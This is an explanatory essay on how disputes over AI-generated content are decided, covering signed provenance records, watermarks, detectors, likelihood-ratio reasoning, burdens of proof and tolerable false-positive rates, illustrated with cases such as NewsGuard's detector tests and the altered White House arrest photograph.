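# Who decides disputes over whether content was made by AI, and who made it

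## Stating what is in dispute

Generative AI systems produce photographs, recordings, text and songs that people often cannot tell from human work. People therefore dispute whether an AI system made a given item, which system it was, and how much of the item a person made. Close inspection rarely settles these disputes. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an online experiment in which 12,500 participants sorted real images from AI-generated ones with about 62% accuracy. Technical marks help when they survive, but a person or institution has to decide when the marks are missing, wrong or contradictory.

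Deciding a dispute starts with the wording of the claim. A provenance claim is about where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. An attribution claim is about who or what made it, whether a person, an AI system, or some combination of the two. The usual accusation, "this is AI", could be either, so the accused does not know what to answer and the judge does not know what to look for.

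### Six questions about one photograph

Jia, Yuan and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent propose in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) that every check begin from a single bounded claim. They keep origin, truth, attribution and authorisation separate because each draws on different evidence. Disputes also concern whether content was later altered and how much a person contributed, which makes six questions in all.

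The answers can differ widely when a real photograph has been retouched with a generative tool. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, made fifteen such pictures for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background in authentic photographs related to the 2026 Iran war. Suppose a newspaper's picture editor uses Google's Gemini to do the same to an agency photograph of a ship.

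1. *Did anyone use AI at all?* Yes. Gemini changed the lighting and the background.
2. *Which system or account produced the item?* Gemini, under the editor's account, produced this version. A camera produced the picture that Gemini started from.
3. *Has anyone altered it since?* Yes, counting from the moment of capture. No, counting from the moment Gemini returned the file. The claimant has to say which version is the starting point.
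4. *How much did a person contribute?* Most of what a viewer would care about. The photographer chose the place, the moment and the framing, and the editor wrote one sentence.
5. *Who is entitled to publish it?* That depends on the newspaper's licence from the agency, including any term on AI editing. Nothing in the pixels bears on it.
6. *Is what it shows true?* Yes, as far as the ship goes. It was there and it was afloat.

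The instruction could instead be one that NewsGuard used for its heavier edits, which asked for a missile hitting the ship and the ship beginning to sink. The system, account and licence would be the same, and the answer on AI use would still be yes, but the picture would now be false. A body that asks only about AI use will treat the two pictures alike. It will also miss deceptions that don't require AI, such as the staged casualties that NewsGuard found among images of the same war.

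News organisations already have a vocabulary for some of this in *Digital Source Type*, a list of metadata terms from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). The list has separate entries for a digital capture from real life, for media that people edited with non-generative tools, for media "edited using Generative AI" and for media "created using Generative AI". Both versions of the ship would probably fall under the generative-editing entry. The terms describe how media was made and don't indicate whether what it shows is true.

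A case from January 2026 raised both the question of whether someone had altered a picture and the question of which system they had used. The White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights lawyer, in tears after her arrest over a protest at a church. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* compared it with a version that the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted earlier, which was the same except that Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) also reported, based on a Google checking tool, that Google's AI had made the change. A later test with the same tool classed the tearful image as authentic, Google could not explain the discrepancy, and the Intercept revised its article and headline. The conflicting results weakened the claim that Google's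 AI had been used, but not the claim that someone had altered the picture, which rested on the earlier copy.

### The kinds of evidence

Content Credentials are signed metadata in the open C2PA format that record a file's origin and edits. The camera or program attaches the record and signs it cryptographically, so later tampering breaks the signature. For the ship, an intact record could list the capture and then the edit in Gemini, but it could not establish that the scene was real. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that valid provenance data does not prove truth and that a reader's trust has to rest on the signer. The paper comes from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition behind the format, so its caution is somewhat more credible. The record is also easy to lose. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) points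 out that a screenshot does not keep the metadata.

A watermark is a signal embedded in content that a matching tool can detect. Google has used one called SynthID since 2023, and it can survive the screenshots that destroy metadata. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how it exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell that had passed through several platforms. A match supports only a narrow claim, since the check described in Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tests for generation or editing by Google's own AI. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, but many other systems do not use it, so the absence of a match does not rule out AI. The checker also makes mistakes. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reported contradictory results for a single video file, and Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking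 charity, found that the tool classed five apparently real images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. Google updated the tool after that investigation.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from content, used to find the same or nearly the same item in a database. Some fingerprints match only exact copies, while others also match copies with minor edits. The second kind can occasionally give two different items the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. A match shows that another copy exists, but not how anyone made it. Often that is enough, as in the Levy Armstrong case, where reporters used image search engines to find Noem's version and so learned the order in which the versions were posted.

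A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. It needs no cooperation from the maker, so it is useful when a file arrives with no history. The estimate depends on how closely the item resembles the material used to calibrate the detector, and Jia and colleagues hold that it cannot by itself establish source, authorship, permission or truth. Detectors also disagree with one another. When NewsGuard ran its fifteen untouched photographs through five detectors, 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were wrong. ScamAI gave six of the wrong verdicts, and two other tools gave none. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the products, but they show that the choice of detector can decide the case.

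Drafts and edit histories include sketches, layer files, saved versions and logs of prompts. They help show how much a person contributed, which none of the technical marks measures well. The research review *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) calls for records, kept as the work proceeds, of who contributed what and how much. Such material can also hurt the person who submits it. In the art community that Shen and colleagues studied, one accused artist published a video to prove that the work was hand-drawn, and critics objected that it began with finished line work and no draft. Records kept during the work should generally count for more than a demonstration made after the accusation.

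Witnesses who saw the event, or saw the work being made, can give evidence about whether a picture is true, which the marks in a file cannot provide. Levy Armstrong's attorney, Jordan Kushner, told The Intercept that he was present at the arrest and that she "definitely wasn't crying". Because he had an obvious interest in the answer, a second recording was useful, and Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

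### Errors, burden and standard

A false positive is human-made or genuine content judged to be AI-made, and a false negative is AI-made content judged to be human-made or genuine. Whether a judgment counts as either error depends on the exact claim in dispute. Of NewsGuard's fifteen lightly retouched photographs, ScamAI flagged fourteen (93%) as AI-generated, while two other detectors, Hive and Sightengine, each flagged four (27%). If the claim is that AI generated the pictures, all fourteen of ScamAI's flags were false positives. If the claim is that someone used AI on the pictures, those flags were correct and the other two detectors each missed eleven. ScamAI's co-founder defended the result on the second reading, saying that the company counts a real image with an AI filter as AI-manipulated. The number of false accusations a given error rate produces also depends on the base rate, the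 share of AI-made items among all those being judged.

The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence or lose the point, so the burden matters most when there is little evidence. A model jury instruction in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) places the burden of authentication on whoever offers a recording to the court. A student accused of using a chatbot would want the opposite, with the burden on the accuser, because it is very hard to prove that one did not use a tool.

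The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before finding a claim proved. Common-law courts usually require a civil claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Bodies outside the courts often name no standard at all. The standard should rise with the harm a mistake would do. Jia and colleagues observe that a detector score may be enough to queue an item for review but far too weak to support a public accusation. How far a single piece of evidence should move the decision-maker depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the content is AI-made than if it is not.

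### Four situations that produce disputes

Many disputes begin with a false accusation. In 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X circulated a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability of AI generation, and some took it as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues report that other images of the same café confirmed the video, and that a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and caused the detector's error. A freelance illustrator accused of using AI usually has less evidence to offer than a head of government. Public doubt about real content also makes it easier for people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

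When metadata has been stripped, the parties argue instead about what its absence means. A screenshot of the ship image, for example, does not carry the original's signed capture record. The missing record may look suspicious, but innocent resharing and deliberate removal have the same result. Visible marks can also be removed, and NewsGuard's testers cropped them off images they had edited with Gemini. Marks can be forged too, and Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. A decision-maker has to ask what happened to the file as it circulated, and should be slow to infer anything from a missing record or mark.

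The parties to an authorship dispute may agree that AI made the item and still disagree about whose it is. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) sets out a procedure for images. An author registers, generates the image from parameters tied to their identity, and produces those parameters if a dispute arises. A program compares the image they yield with the contested one and estimates how likely a forger would be to get that close by chance. The judge accepts the claim if the upper bound on that probability is tiny, for example 2<sup>-50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion. This is very strong evidence of whose parameters fit the image, but it does not show how much the claimant contributed beyond choosing them.

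When both a person and an AI system contributed to a work, the parties may agree on every fact and still want different labels. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a combination of real and synthetic material. Under the guidelines on the EU's AI Act that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, content mixed with human-created material still counts as synthetic, but the duty to mark it does not apply where the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here*, a guide for photographers, lists exposure, colour, cropping and minor retouching as exempt, and says that a replaced sky or an AI-synthesised background can fall outside the exemption. The sinking ship clearly falls outside it, but the ship with the blurred background is arguable, even though everyone agrees that the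 editor used AI.

The optional EU labels draw another distinction among mixed works. The law firm Philip Lee explains that the "Fully AI-Generated" icon is for deepfakes and text with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, while the "Partially AI-Modified" icon is for human-made content that someone has partly changed with AI. Neither icon shows how much of the work a person made, so a dispute over that needs other evidence.

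### The parts of an adjudication

Any procedure for deciding these disputes has the same parts, even if they are unwritten. A claimant asserts something, and a decision-maker rules on it under some burden and standard of proof. A remedy follows, such as a label, a refund or a penalty, and an appeal may correct the result.

The parts of a dispute are easiest to see in a procedure that ordinary people devised themselves. Shen and colleagues studied the "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet used in Chinese online communities where clients commission anime-style drawings. The claimant is a client or bystander who suspects an artist of using AI. Both sides often lodge money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of the commission. The artist draws a new picture live, and recognised artists and experienced clients vote on whether the artist used AI in the disputed one. In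 one case, 157 of 202 voters found against the artist. The remedy is the stake, or sometimes a public apology. In practice the burden of proof falls on the artist, since others may read a refusal to draw as an admission of guilt.

Several parts of this procedure are weak, and the weakest is the claim. The livestream tests whether the artist can draw in a certain way, but the vote is about whether she did so earlier. Members also disagree about whether using AI for ideas, tracing or pose references counts as AI use, so two voters could agree about what happened and vote differently. The standard for winning is also unclear. One accused artist learned only after losing that completing the drawing by hand had never been enough. None of the four stages is an appeal. The study is based on 17 interviews, mostly with accusers and intermediaries, and cannot show how often the votes are wrong.

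More established bodies have the same parts to fill in, and they answer different questions:

- Online platforms decide whether a post carries an AI label or stays up.
- Universities decide whether a student broke the rules on AI assistance.
- Publishers and conferences decide whether a manuscript or review complied with their policies.
- Courts decide whether a recording is admissible and what it proves.
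- Copyright offices decide which parts of a mixed work have a human author.
- Registries and certification schemes record claims about origin or human authorship, and decide which of them to accept.
- Archives and independent verification groups, including fact-checkers, assess whether material is what its source claims.
- Regulators decide whether companies met their legal duties to mark and label; in the EU this falls to national market surveillance authorities.

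## Weighing technical evidence when marks are missing or conflict

Each of these bodies may receive the same technical material: a file, perhaps with a signed record attached, the output of a watermark tool, and a detector's score. Young and colleagues check the signed record first, then the watermark, then the fingerprint, and use detectors as a last resort. This is a good default order for an examiner because it starts with results that settle a narrow point almost completely and ends with results that only make a conclusion more or less likely.

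### The file and its signed record

The examiner should get the earliest available copy of the file and record who supplied it. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests checking an original file, not a screenshot, for the camera model, dates and settings. These fields are unsigned, and anyone can edit them. Young and colleagues give the example of a changed capture date that makes a past catastrophe look current. Unsigned metadata can help the examiner decide where to look next, but it deserves little weight in a contested case.

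A tool checks Content Credentials by confirming that the file contains a signed record, that the signer is on the tool's trust list, and that a code computed from the file matches the code in the record. If all three checks succeed, the examiner knows whose key signed the record and that nobody has changed the file or the record since. The checks do not test the signer's statements, which may be false, leave out something important, or have been made years after the event.

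The value of a valid record therefore depends partly on where it was signed. A cloud provider that generates an image and signs it immediately can know what it is signing. On an ordinary PC, the owner can interfere with the software that writes the record. Young and colleagues think that phones are easier to secure than PCs, and that a conventional offline camera needs built-in secure hardware to support high-confidence results.

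A mismatch between a file and its signed record shows only that this is not the exact file the signer signed. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, note that recompressing or converting a file breaks the match even when the picture looks the same. In the tests behind *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, signed records verified on 99.8% of untouched items and on none after ordinary cropping and re-encoding.

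A missing record is even more ambiguous. Jia and colleagues distinguish a record that nobody ever issued, a record that disappeared in circulation, and a record that is present but no longer valid. A tool that reports all three as "no credentials" puts a photo from a camera that never signs anything in the same category as a generated picture whose record someone stripped. It helps to know what the alleged source normally does. If a news agency signs every photograph it releases, an unsigned photograph attributed to it needs explaining, whereas an unsigned phone video from a bystander does not.

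### Watermarks, earlier copies and detectors

A watermark match may also show which part of an item the AI system made or edited. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a portal that highlights the portions most likely to carry the mark. This could help with mixed works, such as a real interview with a few seconds of synthetic speech. However, a tool that re-renders an entire picture may leave its mark everywhere.

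Failure to find a watermark is weak evidence, partly because many AI systems don't add a reliable one. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The watermark may also have been lost. The European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight site reports that SynthID missed a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen. Jia and colleagues use "durability" to mean the chance that a signal survives the route it is likely to take, and that chance varies widely by route. In one shared test, a watermark called VINE-R was detectable in at least 93% of images after three kinds of AI editing, but in only 36% after conversion to video.

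In the contradictory results that Schenk reported, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second when a chat contained two files, whichever of the two was real. Google fixed this in July 2026. The conflicting answers about the Levy Armstrong picture are more troubling, and The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) sets them out in detail. The answer that called the picture authentic did not mention SynthID and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the picture showed her in tears. A third answer was that SynthID had found no Google AI. Nobody could establish whether the first answer or the third was wrong, because the reporters had not kept the wording of their first prompt and outsiders could not easily run the check without Google's own tool.

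An examiner can avoid some of this by starting a new session for each file, repeating the check, and saving the exact file, the prompt, the full output and the date. A chatbot's answer should count as a watermark reading only if the output shows that the watermark tool ran.

The next step is to search for earlier copies by fingerprint or reverse image search. Young and colleagues never give a fingerprint match high confidence on its own, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

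The detector's score comes last. It is often a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance that AI made the item unless someone has calibrated the score on items of known origin. Even then, the chance depends on the base rate of AI-made items.

### How far a result should move the estimate

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the examiner divides the probability of getting the result if the item is AI-made by the probability of getting it if the item is not. A ratio above 1 points towards AI and a ratio below 1 points away from it. A ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, however striking the result looks. To apply it, the decision-maker turns the prior estimate into odds and multiplies:

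odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A prior of 20% means one AI-made image for every four others, or odds of 0.25. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds turns them back into a probability.

The ratio also separates the examiner's job from the decision-maker's. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes the usual forensic practice, in which the examiner reports the ratio and leaves the decision-maker to set the prior and weigh the consequences of mistakes. An expert who says "this is 95% likely to be fake" has assumed a prior without stating it, and that prior may be wrong for the case.

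All the figures in the following examples are illustrative, and each example starts from a prior of 20%.

Suppose first that an image arrives without Content Credentials. If 95% of genuine images and 90% of generated ones arrive that way, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. The odds that the image is AI-generated go from 0.25 to 0.237, and the estimated probability falls from 20% to 19%. Missing credentials are therefore very weak evidence here, and they point slightly away from AI. If signing became common and only 40% of genuine images lacked credentials, the ratio would be 2.25 and the estimate would rise from 20% to 36%.

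Suppose a tool finds a watermark in the image, and it finds one in 90% of marked output and 0.1% of other images. If every AI-made image in the pool came from a system that marks its output, the likelihood ratio would be 900. The odds that the image is AI-made would rise from 0.25 to 225, a probability above 99%. The probability would stay above 99% even if only half of the AI-made images carried marks.

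Finally, suppose there is a 2% chance that someone planted the mark on a genuine image. A mark now turns up on about 2% of genuine images instead of 0.1%, so the ratio drops from 900 to about 45 and the estimate falls to about 92%. That may be enough to label a post, but it is weak grounds for ending someone's career, since about one in twelve such findings would be wrong.

Forged marks weaken a positive finding more than the removal of marks does. If removal cut the share of marked images in which the tool finds the mark from 90% to 45%, finding a mark would still raise the estimate above 99%. If forgers planted marks on 2% of genuine images, the ratio would fall by a factor of twenty. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in science, makes the general point that a result means little if it would often have appeared anyway. An examiner who finds a mark should therefore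 ask who would gain from putting one there. The 2% is an average and could be far too low for a photograph that embarrasses a government.

The same arithmetic applies when the tool finds nothing. If every AI-made image carried a mark, a negative result would cut the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If half of them did, the estimate would fall only to 12%.

### Adding results together

An examiner can multiply the ratios of several results only if those results are independent, given the true origin of the item. If two detectors each have a ratio of 10 and err independently, the combined ratio is 100 and a 20% prior becomes 96%. If the second simply repeats the first because both learned from the same data, the combined ratio is still 10 and the prior becomes 71%. *Phantom Evidence* likewise argues that adding more hits that share a model or a shortcut soon contributes almost nothing.

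Jia and colleagues recommend grouping signals that share a training source, an issuer or a vulnerability, and assessing each group jointly. Shared infrastructure is easy to overlook. A watermark and a signed record from one provider may depend on the same account system and key registry, so a single breach could corrupt both. Scots criminal law has long had a similar rule. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that one witness's testimony cannot prove a crucial fact under that law, and that corroboration must come from a second independent source. Two detectors trained on the same data would be a poor substitute for two independent sources.

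Young and colleagues instead asked which combinations of results are reliable enough to show the public. They assumed a favourable setting, in which a secure cloud service generates and signs the item, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and links all three to a copy of the signed record. Of the 60 combinations they listed, allowing for attacks and errors, only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of those, the attached record was valid and matched the file exactly. In the other four, the attached record was missing or did not match, but the watermark led to a stored record that matched exactly.

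High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. All 20 combinations depend on an exact match with a signed record, so neither a watermark nor a fingerprint qualifies without one. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This is sensible for a public badge, but it will not help much with most disputes today. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall outside the certified paths until Content Credentials become more common.

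### When valid records disagree

In the procedure of Young and colleagues, a valid record that matches the file ends the inquiry, and there is no need to check the watermark. This works for deciding whether the file is the one that was signed, but it can give a badly wrong answer about whether AI made it.

Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated the problem. They produced images with a valid signed record of ordinary editing and, in the same pixels, a watermark indicating AI generation. Both checks passed. Nobody had to break any cryptography, because the record simply did not mention AI and the specification does not require a signer to mention it. The authors knew of no deployed system that compared the two results. They sort the possibilities by whether a valid record is present and whether a tool finds an AI watermark, and the case with both present splits in two:

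| Signed record | AI watermark | What the pair supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Almost nothing | Origin, editing and truth |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI made or edited at least part of the item | The rest of its history, and whether someone planted the mark |
| Valid | Not found | Who signed, and that the file is unchanged since | Whether the record is true and complete |
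| Valid, discloses AI | Found | AI use, from two signals | How much a person contributed |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | A conflict | Which account is right, or whether both are |

A joint check that applied these categories sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including images that the researchers had cropped, recompressed or degraded the way a screenshot would. But all the images came from 500 AI-generated originals, so the test shows that the rule can sort combinations of signals but doesn't measure how often genuine photographs carry misleading ones. The researchers also signed the records with their own certificate, which a checker with a strict trust list would have rejected. Still, the conflict is real and checking for it takes little effort, so an examiner should run the watermark check even after the signature has passed.

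A conflict may disappear once the examiner asks which version of the file each record describes. Suppose the retouched photograph of the ship has a Google watermark and a valid record of the newspaper's edits that doesn't mention AI. The picture editor may have used Gemini before the newspaper's software signed the file, in which case both signals are accurate but the record is incomplete. Or AI may have made the whole picture, someone may have planted the watermark, or the watermark tool may have given a wrong result. The photographer's original file would show whether AI edited the picture or made all of it. Repeating the watermark check and finding an earlier copy without the watermark would help test the other two explanations.

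Someone can also exploit accurate records to discredit a genuine picture. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that it modified part of the image and adds its watermark. Viewing software that checks only the watermark then labels the photograph as AI-generated or modified, and the attacker cites that label. The best defence is to show more of the record, including a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so that people can see how little the edit mattered. An adjudicator should likewise ask to see the edited region before accepting the label.

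Jia and colleagues hold that any conflicts that still remain should be kept on file as conflicts, with the opposing records intact. In one of their examples, a generated advertisement carries an invisible mark that leads to a signed record at the service that made it. If the two match, they establish which service produced that version, though not whether the advertiser had the right to publish it. If they disagree, the examiner must not simply choose the result with the higher score. This rule is right because the two scores may measure different things, and averaging them would hide the disagreement from anyone hearing an appeal. A decision is still possible, because the party with the burden of proof loses any point that the conflict leaves unproved, and anyone reading the file can see why.

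Their other cases separate claims in the same way. In one, a newsroom receives a recompressed viral video with no credentials. Detectors help it choose which parts to inspect, and reporters then trace the source. Verifying the capture device could support the video's origin without settling whether the caption is accurate, and the editorial record lists those findings separately.

The remaining case concerns an artist who believes that an advertisement imitates protected work. Dated records can show what the artist made and when, but linking that work to a particular model is much harder. Some tests look for signals that the owner placed in the images before anyone trained a model on them. Jia and colleagues report a comparison in which five of nine such methods verified the owner's claim when 10% of the training images carried the signal, and none did at 2%. Most artists contribute far less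 than 2% of a large model's training data, so a failed test is almost no evidence of whether the developer used their work.

### Turning a legal standard into a number

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* goes further than the other papers and tries to convert technical results into legal sufficiency. It combines a signed record, a watermark score and a cryptographic proof that an authorised model produced the item. Each gets a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w* that depends on the legal setting:

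combined score = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*s*₁)(1 − *w*₂*s*₂)(1 − *w*₃*s*₃)

The paper proposes that a commander should need a 95% probability that an item is authentic before using force in a populated area based on it, 85% in an uninhabited area, and 70% for a reversible response without force. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to be admitted in a domestic court. To satisfy the marking duty in the EU's AI Act, a check would still have to find at least 70% of marks after standard processing, with one false alarm in 10,000.

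The tests used 12,000 images, recordings and videos generated by six AI systems. Each went through six kinds of processing, which gave 72,000 samples. The false-alarm rate was set at one in 1,000, and the reported results come from a held-out fifth of the items. The combined system detected 99.9% of untouched items, 92.1% after ordinary processing, 78.4% after another AI model had re-rendered them, and 41.3% after deliberate attempts to remove the marks. With the best single watermark, the last three rates were 86.2%, 67.1% and 24.3%. These results support using several kinds of mark together. The measurements exclude forgery by someone with access to a signing key.

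The conversion into legal terms does not work. For domestic courts the weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Even if all three components score a perfect 1, the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or 0.748. The paper's procedure divides this score by one minus the score to get a "likelihood ratio" of about 3. The threshold is 10, so no item could pass. Yet the paper lists admissibility as supported even for items that another model has re-rendered.

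The mistake is treating odds as a likelihood ratio, because the two are equal only when the prior odds are even. Dividing the 92.1% detection rate by the 0.1% false alarm rate gives a proper ratio of 921, and the 41.3% detection rate after removal attempts still gives 413. But these ratios support only the claim that an item came from a system that marks its output, whereas the party offering a recording usually needs to show that it is genuine. The formula also cannot register a conflict, because a valid record of human editing and an AI watermark would both raise the score.

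The combined system is reported to meet the paper's proposed criterion for the EU marking duty, but it was tested at one false alarm in 1,000 and the criterion requires one in 10,000.

The likelihood-ratio threshold of 10 is the paper's own proposal, and its thresholds are meant as starting points for each jurisdiction to adjust. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what its proponent claims. Neither that rule nor the draft Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes is based on a likelihood ratio. The effect of a ratio of 10 also depends on the prior probability, since it raises a prior of 20% to 71% but a prior of 5% only to 34%.

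Expert evidence in US federal courts must also satisfy the *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, under which the judge screens scientific methods for reliability. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* argues that its system qualifies, partly because it has known error rates and partly because the paper has been submitted for peer review. But submitting a paper does not amount to having it reviewed, and the error rates apply to the detection tests, not to the combined legal score built on them. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) warns that many AI tools may fail *Daubert* without thorough independent validation, and that a court cannot judge an algorithm whose design, data and testing remain undisclosed. A judge would have good reason to exclude the combined score. An expert could more safely present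 the components separately, explaining what the signature verified, which tool found the watermark, and how often that tool reports one where there is none.

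## Setting a tolerable error rate

To decide whether to act on a tool's result, a decision-maker needs more than an expert's correct report of the tool's error rates. The decision also depends on how common AI use is among the items under review and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 90% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, the detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong.

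| Essays written by AI | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, and its vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate in each.

Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but an institution can estimate it from its own flags:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

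If the detector flags 990 of the 10,000 essays, the estimated share written by AI is (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 10%. With 189 flags, it is 1%. The second estimate depends heavily on the assumed 1% false positive rate. If the detector flags 1.89% of human essays, all 189 flags could be errors.

A base rate from one setting should not be applied to another. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cite an estimate that language models were involved in writing at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report that the commercial detector Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews, or about half. The base rate also depends on why a text is being checked, so an essay that a tutor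 picked out because it cites books that don't exist starts with a much higher probability of AI use than one from a routine sweep.

### What each mistake costs

Let *p* be the probability that AI wrote the text, C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a wrongful finding and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed one. Acting against the author has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C<sub>FP</sub>, because it does harm only if the text is human. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

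*p* > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

The probability needed to make a finding depends only on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If a wrongful finding is ten times as harmful as a missed one, the decision-maker needs a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, that the accusation is true. The English jurist William Blackstone used the same ratio in his maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At the university with 10% AI use, a flag is exactly at this threshold, since 900 flags are right and 90 are wrong. With 1% AI use, a flag alone would not justify acting even if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

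A platform that labels social media posts might decide that a wrong label does as much harm as a missing one. The threshold is then 50%, which the example detector passes at 10% AI use and narrowly fails at 1%. If the author can get a wrong label removed within an hour, the platform might count it as half as harmful as a missing one. The threshold then drops to 33%, and the detector passes at both rates.

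A failed course can mean lost fees, a delayed degree and a disciplinary record. If the university considers wrongly failing a student fifty times as bad as letting one AI-written essay through, it needs a 98% probability that an essay was AI-written before it fails someone. A flag from the example detector falls short of that even at 10% AI use. The flag could still justify asking the student to come in and discuss the essay, because an unnecessary conversation is a fairly minor mistake.

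For a criminal exhibit, the harm from each kind of error depends on who offers it. Suppose the prosecution offers a recording of the defendant making a threat. A false positive would deprive the prosecution of genuine evidence, while a false negative could help convict an innocent person. If the false negative is ten times as harmful, a court following the rule would disregard the recording once the probability of AI generation passed 1/11, or about 9%. If the defendant instead offers a video as an alibi, a false positive could help convict an innocent person, and the same ratio raises the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%. The court would therefore disregard a recording with a 50% chance of being fake if the prosecution offered it, but consider it if the defendant did.

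Courts weigh a recording with the rest of the evidence and apply the criminal standard of proof to the charge as a whole, so they do not decide exhibits as in this example. But the example shows why a forensic laboratory should not report "fake" or "genuine" from a single fixed cutoff.

### From costs to a cap on false positives

An institution that screens thousands of texts can use the same rule to work out how many false positives it can tolerate:

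highest tolerable false positive rate = detection rate × (AI share / human share) × (C<sub>FN</sub> / C<sub>FP</sub>)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and a wrongful flag does ten times as much harm as a missed AI text. The limit on wrongful flags is then 1% of human texts if AI wrote 10% of all the texts, and about 0.09% if AI wrote 1%. If a wrongful flag does fifty times as much harm and AI wrote 1% of the texts, the limit is about 0.02%, or two in 10,000 human texts. The formula treats all flags alike, but a score that barely crosses the cutoff is weaker evidence of AI use than the average flagged score, so borderline scores call for extra caution.

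Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first set a limit on the false positive rate, called a policy cap. The institution then runs each candidate detector on texts of known origin and adjusts the cutoff until the false positive rate falls below the cap. After that, it compares how much AI text each detector misses. Using the same cap makes the comparison fair, because a score of 0.9 from one detector doesn't mean the same as 0.9 from another.

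The researchers tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. At a cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, while two other commercial detectors, Originality.ai and GPTZero, flagged 0.11% and 0.71%. An open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%. Depending on the model, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI passages, GPTZero between 0.3% and 2.9%, and Originality.ai between 2.7% and 37%. With a 0.5% cap on the share of human passages wrongly flagged, only Pangram met the limit without losing accuracy.

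*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranks Pangram first among seven detectors, but its results for Originality.ai are the reverse of those in the earlier audit. This time, Originality.ai caught more AI text and also flagged more human text. An institution should rely on a published ranking only for the top place, and should still test the top-ranked detector itself.

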